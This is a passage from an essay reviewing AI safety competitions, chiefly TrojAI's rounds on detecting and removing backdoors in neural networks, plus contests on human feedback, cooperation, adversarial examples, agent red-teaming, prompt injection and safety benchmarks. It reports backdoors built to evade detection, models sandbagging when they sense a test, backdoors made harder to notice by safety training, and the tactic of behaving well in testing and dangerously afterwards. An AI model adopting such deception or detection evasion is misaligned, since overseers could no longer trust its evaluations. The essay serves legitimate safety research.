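
NIST intended the rounds to get steadily harder, but the results do not fall steadily. RoboCup made the same game harder by removing aids, whereas TrojAI mostly switched to a different kind of model. The difference between a score of 1.00 on small simulated agents and 0.72 on malware detectors a year later therefore reflects the change of model more than progress in detection.

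A few changes were closer to true relaxations. Between March and April 2021, NIST kept the task the same but cut the number of example models from 1,656 to 48. The best cross-entropy hardly changed, from 0.252 to 0.256. However, the teams had just practised on the larger set, so 48 examples might not have been enough for a newcomer.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Teams converged on two approaches. The first, weight analysis, examines a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. A program calculates statistics, such as the average and largest weight, for each layer of every example model. A simple classifier learns which statistics separate the clean models from the backdoored ones, and can then classify models it has never seen.

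This approach is fast. ICSI checked all the models in the PDF malware round in about ten minutes and scored 0.99. But the approach works best when the new model closely resembles the examples, as the two object detection rounds showed. In the August 2022 round, which had two model designs and one dataset, a method that looked for a simple dividing line between clean and backdoored weights scored 0.96. In the February 2023 round, which had three designs and several datasets, the same method scored 0.52. ICSI's version of weight analysis scored 0.75, while the best detector of the other kind scored 0.93.

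Weight analysis also benefited because NIST made many of the models by training published ones further. NIST preferred to train from scratch, but that cost too much for larger kinds of model. A detector could subtract the published model's weights and examine only what had changed, which Reese and colleagues say made detection much easier. An organisation could do the same with a downloaded, altered copy of a well-known model, but not with a model that the supplier had trained from scratch while keeping the earlier versions private.

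When models do start from scratch, equivalent parts can end up in different positions, so comparing the models weight by weight is not very informative. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them partly solved this. On one set of small image classifiers, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards information about position, and it made detection worse on some models that shared a starting point.

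ICSI also found that accuracy fell as models grew, even when the data and type of trigger were the same. A large model has room for many small changes that are hard to notice individually. It also produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which of them matter. But large models are expensive to make, and the language model rounds supplied only 11 or 12. The larger and smaller models also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole decline.

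### Searching for the trigger

The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a program adds a patch to ordinary pictures and adjusts it repeatedly until the model puts them all in one class. A large enough patch can do this to almost any classifier, but if a very small one works on nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

The search takes much longer than weight analysis because the program must repeat it for every class an attacker might have chosen. It takes far longer still on object detectors, since each picture contains many possible objects and positions. Several existing programs would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. Purdue University's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most likely classes and regions of the picture.

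Text caused a different problem because a program can't gradually change one word into another, the way it can make a patch slightly redder. Purdue's PICCOLO avoided this by working with mixtures of words, in which each word has a probability. It then checked whether the model reacted unusually strongly to any of the most probable words. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

Trigger inversion therefore scaled to larger models better than weight analysis did, but only because researchers kept redesigning it. For large language models, Purdue's BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to give a particular sentence whenever it sees the trigger tends to complete that sentence when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as an opening and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns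 an abnormally high probability.

BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round. That round had only 12 test models, but BAIT also averaged 0.98 across 125 language models, most of which its developers had prepared. Six months later, no entry in the next language model round reached 0.6.

The two rounds differed in several ways, so it is hard to say what caused the collapse. The April backdoors all produced responses with fixed wording, which BAIT relies on. NIST's team also studied a language model with a backdoor that made its answers condescending, which leaves no particular sentence to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that subtle triggers, such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation, make the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

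Even on smaller models, trigger inversion can fail because it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Indiana University researchers on one of the TrojAI teams designed a backdoor that evades this kind of search but works as well as an ordinary one.

### Had the detectors learned about backdoors or about the round?

NIST could investigate this because it had kept the teams' programs. NIST's *License* allowed its staff to use submitted containers both for experiments and to help design later rounds. The staff took detectors from the image classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from all three rounds.

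Many detectors did well only on the round they were entered in. A detector from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December 2020 round but poorly on the other two. SRI's detectors for February 2021 did poorly on the two earlier rounds. A team from Purdue and Rutgers improved with each round, and by February 2021 some of its entries also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December ones. All of these models were image classifiers, so this was a fairly mild test of whether a detector could handle unfamiliar models.

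The teams do not seem to have learned the test set from the leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout set. In February 2021, detectors often did much better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the holdout set. Hiding the data prevented overfitting to the test set, but not to the process that produced the models. All three sets came from that process, so a detector could rely on one of its peculiarities and still pass on the holdout set.

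NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that a score applies only to the dataset on which NIST measured it. The test set for the February 2021 round was also a small sample, with 288 models out of the roughly 900 million that the settings NIST could vary allowed.

An average could also hide a serious gap. In the January 2022 round, 25 of the better detectors were 86% accurate on most models, but only 32% accurate on those with one type of trigger phrase. An attacker who knew this would choose that type. Across rounds, the detectors worked well on different datasets and familiar model designs. Their accuracy depended more on training settings, such as how long NIST had trained a model, which a buyer might not know.

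The teams' detectors made different mistakes. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, one of NIST's partners, combined each team's best entry, and the combination beat the best single entry in ten of the first 11 rounds. In April 2021 it reduced the cross-entropy from 0.256 to 0.146. The laboratory fitted the combination using other models from the same test set, which gave it an advantage over the original entries. Still, an organiser who rewards only the winner may be ignoring useful information in the other entries.

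Once teams had met the target, they often switched to more experimental methods and their scores got worse, so a team's last entry was not necessarily its best. DARPA had hoped for this kind of risk-taking when it set a low pass mark in LAGR.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

NIST set standards for the models it included. In the April 2024 round, for instance, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. This ensured that each backdoor was real, but an attacker may not need such reliability. A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough if the model has thousands of users or the attacker can try again.

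Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, another partner, therefore ran the teams' detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. For the question-answering round of August 2023, the detectors' ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05 on these models, even though most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure for which NIST had required at least 0.75.

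Four detectors that scored perfectly on language models in the April 2024 round were also tested on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a strong reason not to rely much on the perfect scores. The test took little extra work because the models and detectors already existed. NIST has since published more than 28,000 leftover models, although NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) cautions that some may be poorly trained.

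### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some clean models behaved as if they had backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise cows, so a patch of grass can change its answer. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They caused many false alarms, which teams had to develop ways to filter out. Purdue's Ex-Ray, for example, treats a reconstructed trigger as natural if it just contains features that normally distinguish the two classes.

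NIST tried to limit the problem by training models to high accuracy and making them harder to fool with small changes to their inputs. This made the scoring fairer but the models less typical, since a model from an unknown supplier may not have been trained this way.

The scoring rule also counted every natural trojan as a mistake by the detector. That is right if the aim is to catch saboteurs, but a buyer who wants a safe model may not care whether anyone planted the weakness, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it either way. NIST knew which backdoors it had planted but had no complete list of the natural ones, so it could not easily have given credit for finding them.

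### Removing a backdoor

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and added a second problem, which was to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. A large model may be too expensive to throw away. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the backdoor's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model the first factor is always 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

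In the image classification round of June 2024, SRI's best method scored at least 0.94. It corrected the model's internal signals by comparing them with those from 300 reference images, which it had learned to do from other backdoored models.

Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry in the October 2024 round had a fidelity of 0.52. By a rough calculation from the published averages, an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because clean models count as fully repaired if left alone. After the best entry's repairs, the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its models then scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is about the same as guessing, compared with about 59% for untouched models.

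Removal is also harder to judge than detection. The organisers could test whether the trigger they had planted still worked, but a low success rate for that trigger doesn't prove the backdoor is gone, and a buyer doesn't have the trigger to test. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved.

### Why did so few outsiders take part?

TrojAI's leaderboard was open to anyone, and IARPA wanted researchers from around the world to use it. Reese and colleagues write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved". Outside researchers did use the published models in their own work.

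The entry requirements may have been part of the reason. An outside team needed a contact person at an institution, had to package its detector as a container, and could wait a long time to find out why the detector had failed to start. The contracted teams had funding for this work. A student with a promising idea might have preferred to test it on the published models and write a paper.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and 2023, required less from entrants. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants in the detection track submitted only their predictions, up to five times a day, and the reward was $50,000. The 2023 contest turned to language models, and CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants in the detection track for smaller models and 121 in the one for larger models. These figures suggest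 that an easier format and prize money attract people, though some may have joined both tracks or signed up without doing much. The drawback, which NIST had avoided, is that entrants who have the test models can study them by hand.

In one track of the 2022 NeurIPS contest, entrants supplied the backdoored models and tried to make them hard to detect. NIST had made all of TrojAI's test models, so detectors there faced only the backdoors NIST had thought of. The NeurIPS organisers' server first checked that each backdoor met the requirements, then tested detectors on the models. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) reports that few researchers had studied backdoors designed to escape detection, and that entrants greatly improved on strong existing methods for detecting backdoors and reconstructing triggers.

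Entries like these could become the test models for a later round, which would make it harder for detectors to rely on one organiser's habits. But some entrants would get better at hiding backdoors, and anyone could use what they learned.

SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two backdoor contests in 2024. One used a language model with a backdoor that made it agree to harmful requests. The other gave every entrant the same image classifier with 16 backdoors, four of them secret. It tested whether people could understand what a method had found by showing each reconstructed trigger to 100 survey participants, who chose what it depicted from eight options.

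The Software Engineering Institute's entry came second. When a backdoor was triggered by a picture of a clownfish, 92% of participants chose correctly, but when the trigger was an elephant-skin texture, only 5% did, which is worse than guessing. A detector can find a trigger without giving people any idea what it is, and TrojAI's scores would not have shown whether people could identify it.

### What has changed since

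TrojAI's largest language models had about 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not cover reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues say defences for language models lag behind attacks, and they cite experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors. In some cases, training against bad behaviour taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

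Agents may also need a different kind of test. TrojAI's detectors inspected finished models before anyone used them, but more recent attacks target an agent's memory or the documents it consults. A clean model could therefore pass inspection and later misbehave without any change to its weights.

Some tools can recognise when a backdoor is active. The Software Engineering Institute trained simple classifiers to do this using the internal signals of language models from the April 2024 round. The best classifier for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. But training the classifiers required examples that contained the trigger, which a buyer would not have.

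## What have other AI safety contests produced?

Unlike TrojAI, most contests on AI safety problems have had only one or two editions, so their organisers had little chance to remove simplifications. They have tried a wider range of formats, however:

| Contest | What entrants supplied | Main simplification | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, from 2018 | image classifiers | two kinds of picture, three fixed attacks | accuracy under attack |
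| BASALT, 2021 and 2022 | programs that play Minecraft | a video game with four known tasks | people comparing pairs of videos |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | sets of test questions | only the models of the time | strength and importance of the finding |
| Melting Pot, 2023 | groups of game-playing agents | small two-dimensional games | average reward of the entrant's own agents |
| Concordia, 2024 | code built around a language model | role-play in text, one small model | scores in unfamiliar scenarios |
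| SafeBench, 2024–25 | new safety benchmarks | none set by the organiser | a panel of judges |
| Gray Swan challenge, 2025 | attacks on AI agents | prepared scenarios | successful attacks |
| gpt-oss challenge, 2025 | reports of new weaknesses | two models that anyone could download | a panel of judges |

### Tasks with no written reward

The MineRL BASALT contests, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 2022, set tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reinforcement learning reward, such as building a beautiful waterfall. Entrants wrote programs that played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build with blocks. The programs had to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen up animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the village's style. For each task, entrants received a short English description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward.

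Human judges watched videos of two programs attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that works much like chess ratings, and put the ratings for each task on a common scale:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an entry's rating, μ the average rating and σ the spread of the ratings. Dividing by at least 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the contest when all entries behave similarly, as they did on the house task in 2021.

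The judging let the organisers keep the rules loose, since any way of doing the task well counted as progress. But *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes drawbacks. The judging required thousands of comparisons. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, so close that a second round of judging might have changed their order. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one, so teams had no good way to tell whether a change had helped.

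This may be one reason few people took part. BASALT had about 300 registered participants and 271 entries in 2021. A sister contest, also in Minecraft but with a written reward function, had about 450 participants and 1,190 entries. Only about five BASALT teams did more than modify or extend the organisers' baseline program.

The organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, in which they included copying recordings as well as learning from people's judgements. The winning team in 2021, KAIROS, trained a classifier on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and mountains, and wrote many of the program's actions by hand. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. The model was right more than 80% of the time, but using it as a reward did not visibly improve the program's behaviour, so the team left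 it out. NotYourRL ran short of time and generated the preferences automatically, so its result was not a fair test of learning from people. The organisers also offered ten hours of live human feedback for retraining each leading entry, but none of the top teams used it.

For 2022, the organisers kept the four tasks but gave entrants VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned from videos of people playing Minecraft and could already explore its world. The number of teams rose from 37 to 63. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

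| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp won by dividing each task into parts. It used trained models to find a cave or an animal, and scripts for most steps a person could spell out, including fixed sequences of moves for building walls and doors. UniTeam's program searched recordings of human play for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player did next. KAIROS and KABasalt did try to learn from people's preferences, and both finished slightly below the baseline.

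The organisers had expected that a team might score well without following the contest's purpose, so they asked each adviser to award a separate $1,000 research prize. KAIROS and KABasalt were among the recipients. These prizes rewarded work on the methods BASALT was meant to promote, but they also confirm that those methods were not yet the best way to win the contest.

It is hard to say how much the entries improved between the two years. TrueSkill scores are relative to the other entries, so a 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared with a 0.67 in 2021. Milani and colleagues report better performance, and their judges called 28–44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task, down from 80% the year before. But the second year had different judges, and fewer draws could also mean that the entries had become more varied. Much of any real improvement probably came from VPT.

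The organisers later published material that would make such comparisons possible. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) includes 13,928 recordings of people doing the tasks and 3,049 of the judges' comparisons, which took 273 hours. The comparisons cover 17 players, including the two experts and the best 13 teams of 2022. Researchers can have judges compare a new program with videos of those same players, a fixed reference that BASALT lacked while it was running.

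### Cooperating with strangers

In RoboCup's drop-in games, robots had to play with unfamiliar teammates, but everyone on a team shared the goal of winning the match. The 2023 Melting Pot contest used games in which the players' interests only partly overlap. In one called Clean Up, cleaning benefits everyone but takes time away from collecting rewards, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others.

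In the Melting Pot Contest, each team trained a group of agents for each of four games. The organisers then mixed these with unfamiliar agents that the organisers had trained. In some scenarios most of the agents were the team's, and in others most were the organisers'. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 hidden ones. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of the 23 teams in the final did better than the best existing baseline.

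The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. These rules included a way to tell its own agents from strangers. The organisers had assumed that agents would not exploit this distinction, because they were thinking of agents that learn. Since a team's score counted only its own agents' rewards, treating strangers badly did not directly lower it. In one video, two agents from the same team worked together to kill the only stranger and then shared the territory. Strangers often scored poorly in games with high-scoring teams.

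In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later examined which abilities each scenario required and how the entries had done. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. Several of these researchers had also co-written the contest's report, so they had no obvious reason to make the contest look bad.

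Hidden scenarios did not prevent any of this. The organisers had deliberately built them to resemble the public ones and concluded afterwards that they were too similar. Teams had also received scores on twelve of the 51 during a ten-day practice round and could adjust their agents. A larger problem was that the organisers defined cooperation as reaching one's own goals in ways that also benefit others, but the score did not measure the benefit to others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest also measuring the effect on the strangers.

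They also regret averaging the scores across games, because the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. BASALT's 2021 results showed the same pattern, as KAIROS won with an outstanding score on the waterfall task but was slightly below average on two of the other three. Shah and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three teams was good at a different task, because this suggested that the tasks measured different things. Both reactions are reasonable, but an organiser who wants general ability should not let one excellent result make up for several poor ones.

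Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest in 2024, in which the agents interacted through text. A language model acted as game master, deciding what happened after each action. In one scenario, workers decided whether to strike. A strike raised everyone's wages if enough of them joined, but each worker earned more that day by going to work.

All entries had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, for instance to give an agent a memory or help it with calculations. Like RoboCup's Aibo, the model was a standard platform, so teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. The organisers also included some uncooperative strangers to test whether agents could avoid being exploited.

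*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 197 people took part and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Agents had particular trouble with scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour.

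These low scores do not necessarily mean that language models are bad at cooperating. Smith and colleagues warn that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, where several entrants reported much higher scores. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. It was small even by 2024 standards, and current models would probably do much better, though the contest does not show by how much.

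Concordia kept Melting Pot's aim but replaced its games, agents and scoring, so the organisers could not measure whether agents had become more cooperative since the year before. They could still apply some of what they had learned from Melting Pot.

### A second stage that never opened

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge had explicit stages from the start. An adversarial example is an input designed to fool a model, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Most research at the time allowed only small changes to an existing image. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wanted to let attackers use any picture, since a real attacker would not obey such a limit.

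They instead simplified the classifier's job to telling birds from bicycles, and allowed only pictures that human judges unanimously found obvious. A classifier could also decline to answer, as long as it got at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right. It failed if it ever confidently called a bird a bicycle or the reverse.

The first stage of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge was a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two altered their pixels. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced that the pictures, attacks and scoring software were already public. In the second stage, anyone would be able to attack the published classifiers with their own pictures. Half of the prize money would go to whoever built the first classifier to go unbroken for 90 days, and the rest to people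 who broke a classifier.

Attackers would have made the second stage harder over time. The organisers planned to publish each week's attacks, and a new classifier could enter only if it withstood all earlier successful ones. RoboCup's committees, by contrast, have to argue every year about what to change. A weakness of the plan is that the prizes for attackers were to be small, and surviving for 90 days means little if nobody tries hard to break the classifier.

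Entrants made quick progress in the warm-up. An ordinary classifier supplied by the organisers was right on 92.2% of the rotated and shifted pictures, but on only 1.6% and 4.0% of the pictures from the two attacks that altered pixels. These figures leave out the fifth of the pictures on which a classifier was least confident. By January 2019 the best entry scored at least 95% on every attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on all three.

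The organisers then announced on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, and the announcement is still there. The project's code was last changed in September 2020, according to its listing in the directory Good First Issue, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. There is no sign that the second stage opened or that anyone formally cancelled it.

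The second stage mattered because the warm-up was never supposed to settle much. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many entries would be fitted to the three known attacks and fail against others. A perfect score therefore showed that entrants could beat those three attacks, and only the second stage could have shown more. Nobody has explained publicly why the second stage did not happen. Unlike RoboCup, the challenge had no date for its next stage and no annual event that people expected, so it was easy to let it lapse.

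### Do larger models get worse at anything?

Language models usually improve as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize asked people to find tasks on which larger models do worse, because such a task might reveal a problem that will get worse as models grow. Entrants submitted test questions, results from GPT-3 models of several sizes, and an argument for why the task mattered. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a prize pool of up to $250,000, including $100,000 for one grand prize.

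The contest had two rounds, but the second was no harder than the first. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results from other models, and could then improve their task and resubmit it. This is a sensible use of a second round when entries depend on careful design. In BASALT, by contrast, entrants learned what the judges thought of their work only after the contest ended.

The organisers tested models with up to 280 billion parameters and identified eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training. Performance still got steadily worse on only four of the eleven tasks. On most of the others, it fell and then rose again.

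Wei and colleagues think these tasks contain an easier task that some models do instead of the intended one. Suppose a model is told to copy a well-known proverb in which one word has been changed. A small model may not have learned the proverb, so it has no tendency to restore the original word. A medium-sized model has learned it and writes the familiar version. A large model has also learned it but follows the instruction to copy the changed one. If this is right, some of the failures go away as models get larger. The researchers worked at Google and tested Google's own model, PaLM, but anybody with a large enough model could repeat the test because the contest had produced questions that others could reuse.

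*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The small models did better on 115 of the problems (7.7%), averaging 66.1% on them against the large models' 41.5%. The gap is this large partly because the researchers selected the problems on which small models were ahead. Still, the result suggests that size alone doesn't yet remove every failure of this kind.

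### Paying people to break models

Entrants in red-teaming contests look for failures that others then have to fix. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, invited the public to attack 22 models in four waves. The models were working as agents, and contestants tried to make them break the rules they had been given. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

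That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates close to 100% across different models and scenarios. Both figures can be right because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and reuse what works, but the example shows why a low rate per attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe against a determined person.

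The totals are also a poor basis for ranking the models. Contestants choose how much effort to spend on each model, so a model may have a low count because it resists attacks or because people found another one more rewarding. The main result, that contestants successfully attacked all kinds of models, doesn't depend on a precise ranking.

A later public contest concentrated on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The organisers made a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, covering 41 kinds of bad behaviour. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the testing software is public, but most of the attacks are not. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. The British and American government institutes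 for AI security received everything. Other researchers can see some of the attacks on models with public weights and can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark.

RoboCup could publish its teams' code because nobody can do much harm with a soccer program. Graded access is a reasonable substitute for publication when the entries are attacks that people could misuse. Keeping the attacks private also makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test, but outsiders then have to rely on the organisers for the full results.

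OpenAI ran a contest in August 2025, shortly after releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025) reports in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest, held on Kaggle, had a $500,000 prize pool and asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. Durner, who took part, counts more than 600 submissions and says that the jury included people from leading AI companies. Fifteen teams later presented their work.

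Asking for new weaknesses avoids rewarding people for finding the same one thousands of times, but it requires expert judges to decide what is new and important. Durner's findings included cases where a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which a simple count of successful attacks could easily miss. Another entry included code for repeating its analysis, and its finding also held for a different OpenAI model.

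Because the weights are public, researchers will still be able to check these reports years from now, even if OpenAI stops offering the models. That is not true of most of the models in the Gray Swan contest. But OpenAI could not fix the copies people had already downloaded, so the findings were mainly useful for later models and for building safeguards around the existing ones.

### Paying people to write the tests

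The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a contest called SafeBench that offered prizes for new benchmarks instead of high scores on an old one. It opened in March 2024 and accepted entries until February 2025. It covered robustness, monitoring, alignment, and uses of AI that improve safety. The Center's *$250K in Prizes* says that entrants had to publish their code and data by default, but that the organisers would decide case by case for benchmarks that dealt with dangerous abilities.

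The contest received nearly 100 entries. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate the results. The second criterion is the most interesting because a benchmark can accurately measure something that nobody would benefit from improving. The listed criteria do not include how long a benchmark is likely to last before saturating.

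Eight entries won prizes, and three of them received $50,000 each. One of the three, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents can do useful work while someone tries to hijack them. Another, Cybench, is a cybersecurity benchmark that came out of a collaboration between two Stanford research groups, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

AgentDojo, a SafeBench winner, has clearly been useful to others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used it as the basis for a red-teaming contest. It is less clear how much the prize contributed to this. The developers' own announcement, Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, notes that they had presented the benchmark at NeurIPS in 2024 and that it had already attracted a lot of interest. SafeBench accepted papers published since the contest opened, so some of the prize money probably rewarded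 work that researchers would have done anyway. Evidence that people still use the other winners is harder to find.

### Methods, data or rankings?

Data is the most common lasting product of these contests. BASALT left recordings and human judgements, the Inverse Scaling Prize left test questions, the Gray Swan contests left collections of attacks, and SafeBench produced benchmarks. In all of these except BASALT, entrants were asked to make the data. An organiser who collects test questions has something useful as soon as the entries arrive, even if the contest never runs again.

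The methods from these contests have been less successful. The warm-up for Unrestricted Adversarial Examples produced classifiers that resisted all three attacks, and the best one is open source. BASALT's leading teams published their programs, but GoUp's scripts for building a Minecraft house are of little use for anything else. UniTeam's idea of looking up similar situations and KAIROS's preference-learning methods are more general, and a third edition might have shown whether other teams could improve on them. Most of these contests ended before anyone had a reason to build on an earlier entry, whereas B-Human's code became valuable in RoboCup because teams could use it at the next tournament.

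Melting Pot and Concordia come closest to having produced only rankings, and Melting Pot's ranking is a doubtful measure of cooperation. But several Melting Pot teams improved on the published results with agents that learned, the Concordia organisers released the entrants' code, and both contests left scenarios that other researchers can use. Their most useful result was probably what the organisers learned about their own scoring by watching videos and analysing individual scenarios after the ranking was finished.

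Data also goes out of date. The Inverse Scaling Prize's questions are still usable, but the trend that made most of them interesting disappeared in larger models. Collections of attacks have a similar problem. A company can use them to check that it has fixed old vulnerabilities, but a model that resists all 2,679 known attacks could still fail against new ones, as could the classifier that scored 100% in the bird-and-bicycle warm-up, so someone still has to let people try new attacks.

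## Which safety problems suit a staged competition?

Like a benchmark, a staged competition needs a task and a score that researchers accept, so the arguments for safety competitions and safety benchmarks overlap. The main objections also apply to both, but some safety problems are exempt from most of them.

### The case for a race to the top

*Race to the Top*, an essay posted on the EA Forum when safety benchmarks were still rare, argues that creating them should be a high priority. Good benchmarks would show the field which lines of work were productive, so it could put more resources into them. They would also give researchers, especially in China, a professional reason to work on safety, and regulators could use the results in audits. The essay argues that too few good benchmarks will appear without deliberate encouragement. It suggests competitions and prizes as one way to get more,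 along with "benchmark roadmaps" of tests the field may need later.

RoboCup's history supports the argument about incentives fairly well, since a yearly tournament kept university teams working on localisation and walking for decades. The argument about audits is harder to support, because an auditor has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to use, and a correct ranking of entrants doesn't show that.

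Safety tests are also no longer rare, and the harder problem now is deciding which to trust. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, which seems to date from early 2025, describes dozens of benchmarks that companies, governments and private groups had introduced over the previous two years.

### A model's aims are not visible

Nobody can directly observe an AI model's goals. A model may give an honest answer because its training made it honest, or because lying would have gained it nothing in that test. An organiser who doesn't know which explanation is true can't mark an entrant's diagnosis right or wrong.

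The organiser can plant a flaw and ask entrants to find it, as NIST did with backdoors in TrojAI. The organiser then knows the right answer, but the flaw is artificial. Several TrojAI detectors worked only on models from one round, and the scoring counted naturally occurring weaknesses as false alarms. Planting a secret goal in a model would probably cause similar problems. A goal instilled by training on a few thousand examples may leave different traces from one that emerged unnoticed during ordinary training.

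DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could also count real flaws that its organizers hadn't planted, because triggering a software flaw demonstrates that it exists. Nobody has an equally good way to confirm that a model has an aim that nobody planted.

Another reply is to score what a model does without judging its aims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it uses to test how well AI models can hack. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute did not intentionally plant any route into the network. It could still tell whether a model had succeeded, because the model had to recover the scrambled password of a particular administrator account.

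Control evaluations go further. According to Transformer, they test whether an AI could defeat its developers' safety measures, on the assumption that it is trying to. Human red-teamers, often with help from AI, propose strategies such as behaving well during testing and dangerously afterwards. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops these tests, compares them to bank security, since banks assume that some tellers are dishonest and take precautions against all of them.

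A control evaluation gives an organiser a known right answer, because the red team knows what it tried to do, and it doesn't require anyone to determine the model's goals. But the result depends on how good the red team is, since a safeguard that stops unimaginative attackers may fail against a model that uses an attack they didn't think of.

### When a better score hides worse behaviour

Even when organisers can measure something closely related to safety, entrants may raise the score without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run, separate from any production model. Google penalised the model for getting good marks without properly doing the task, and the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning.

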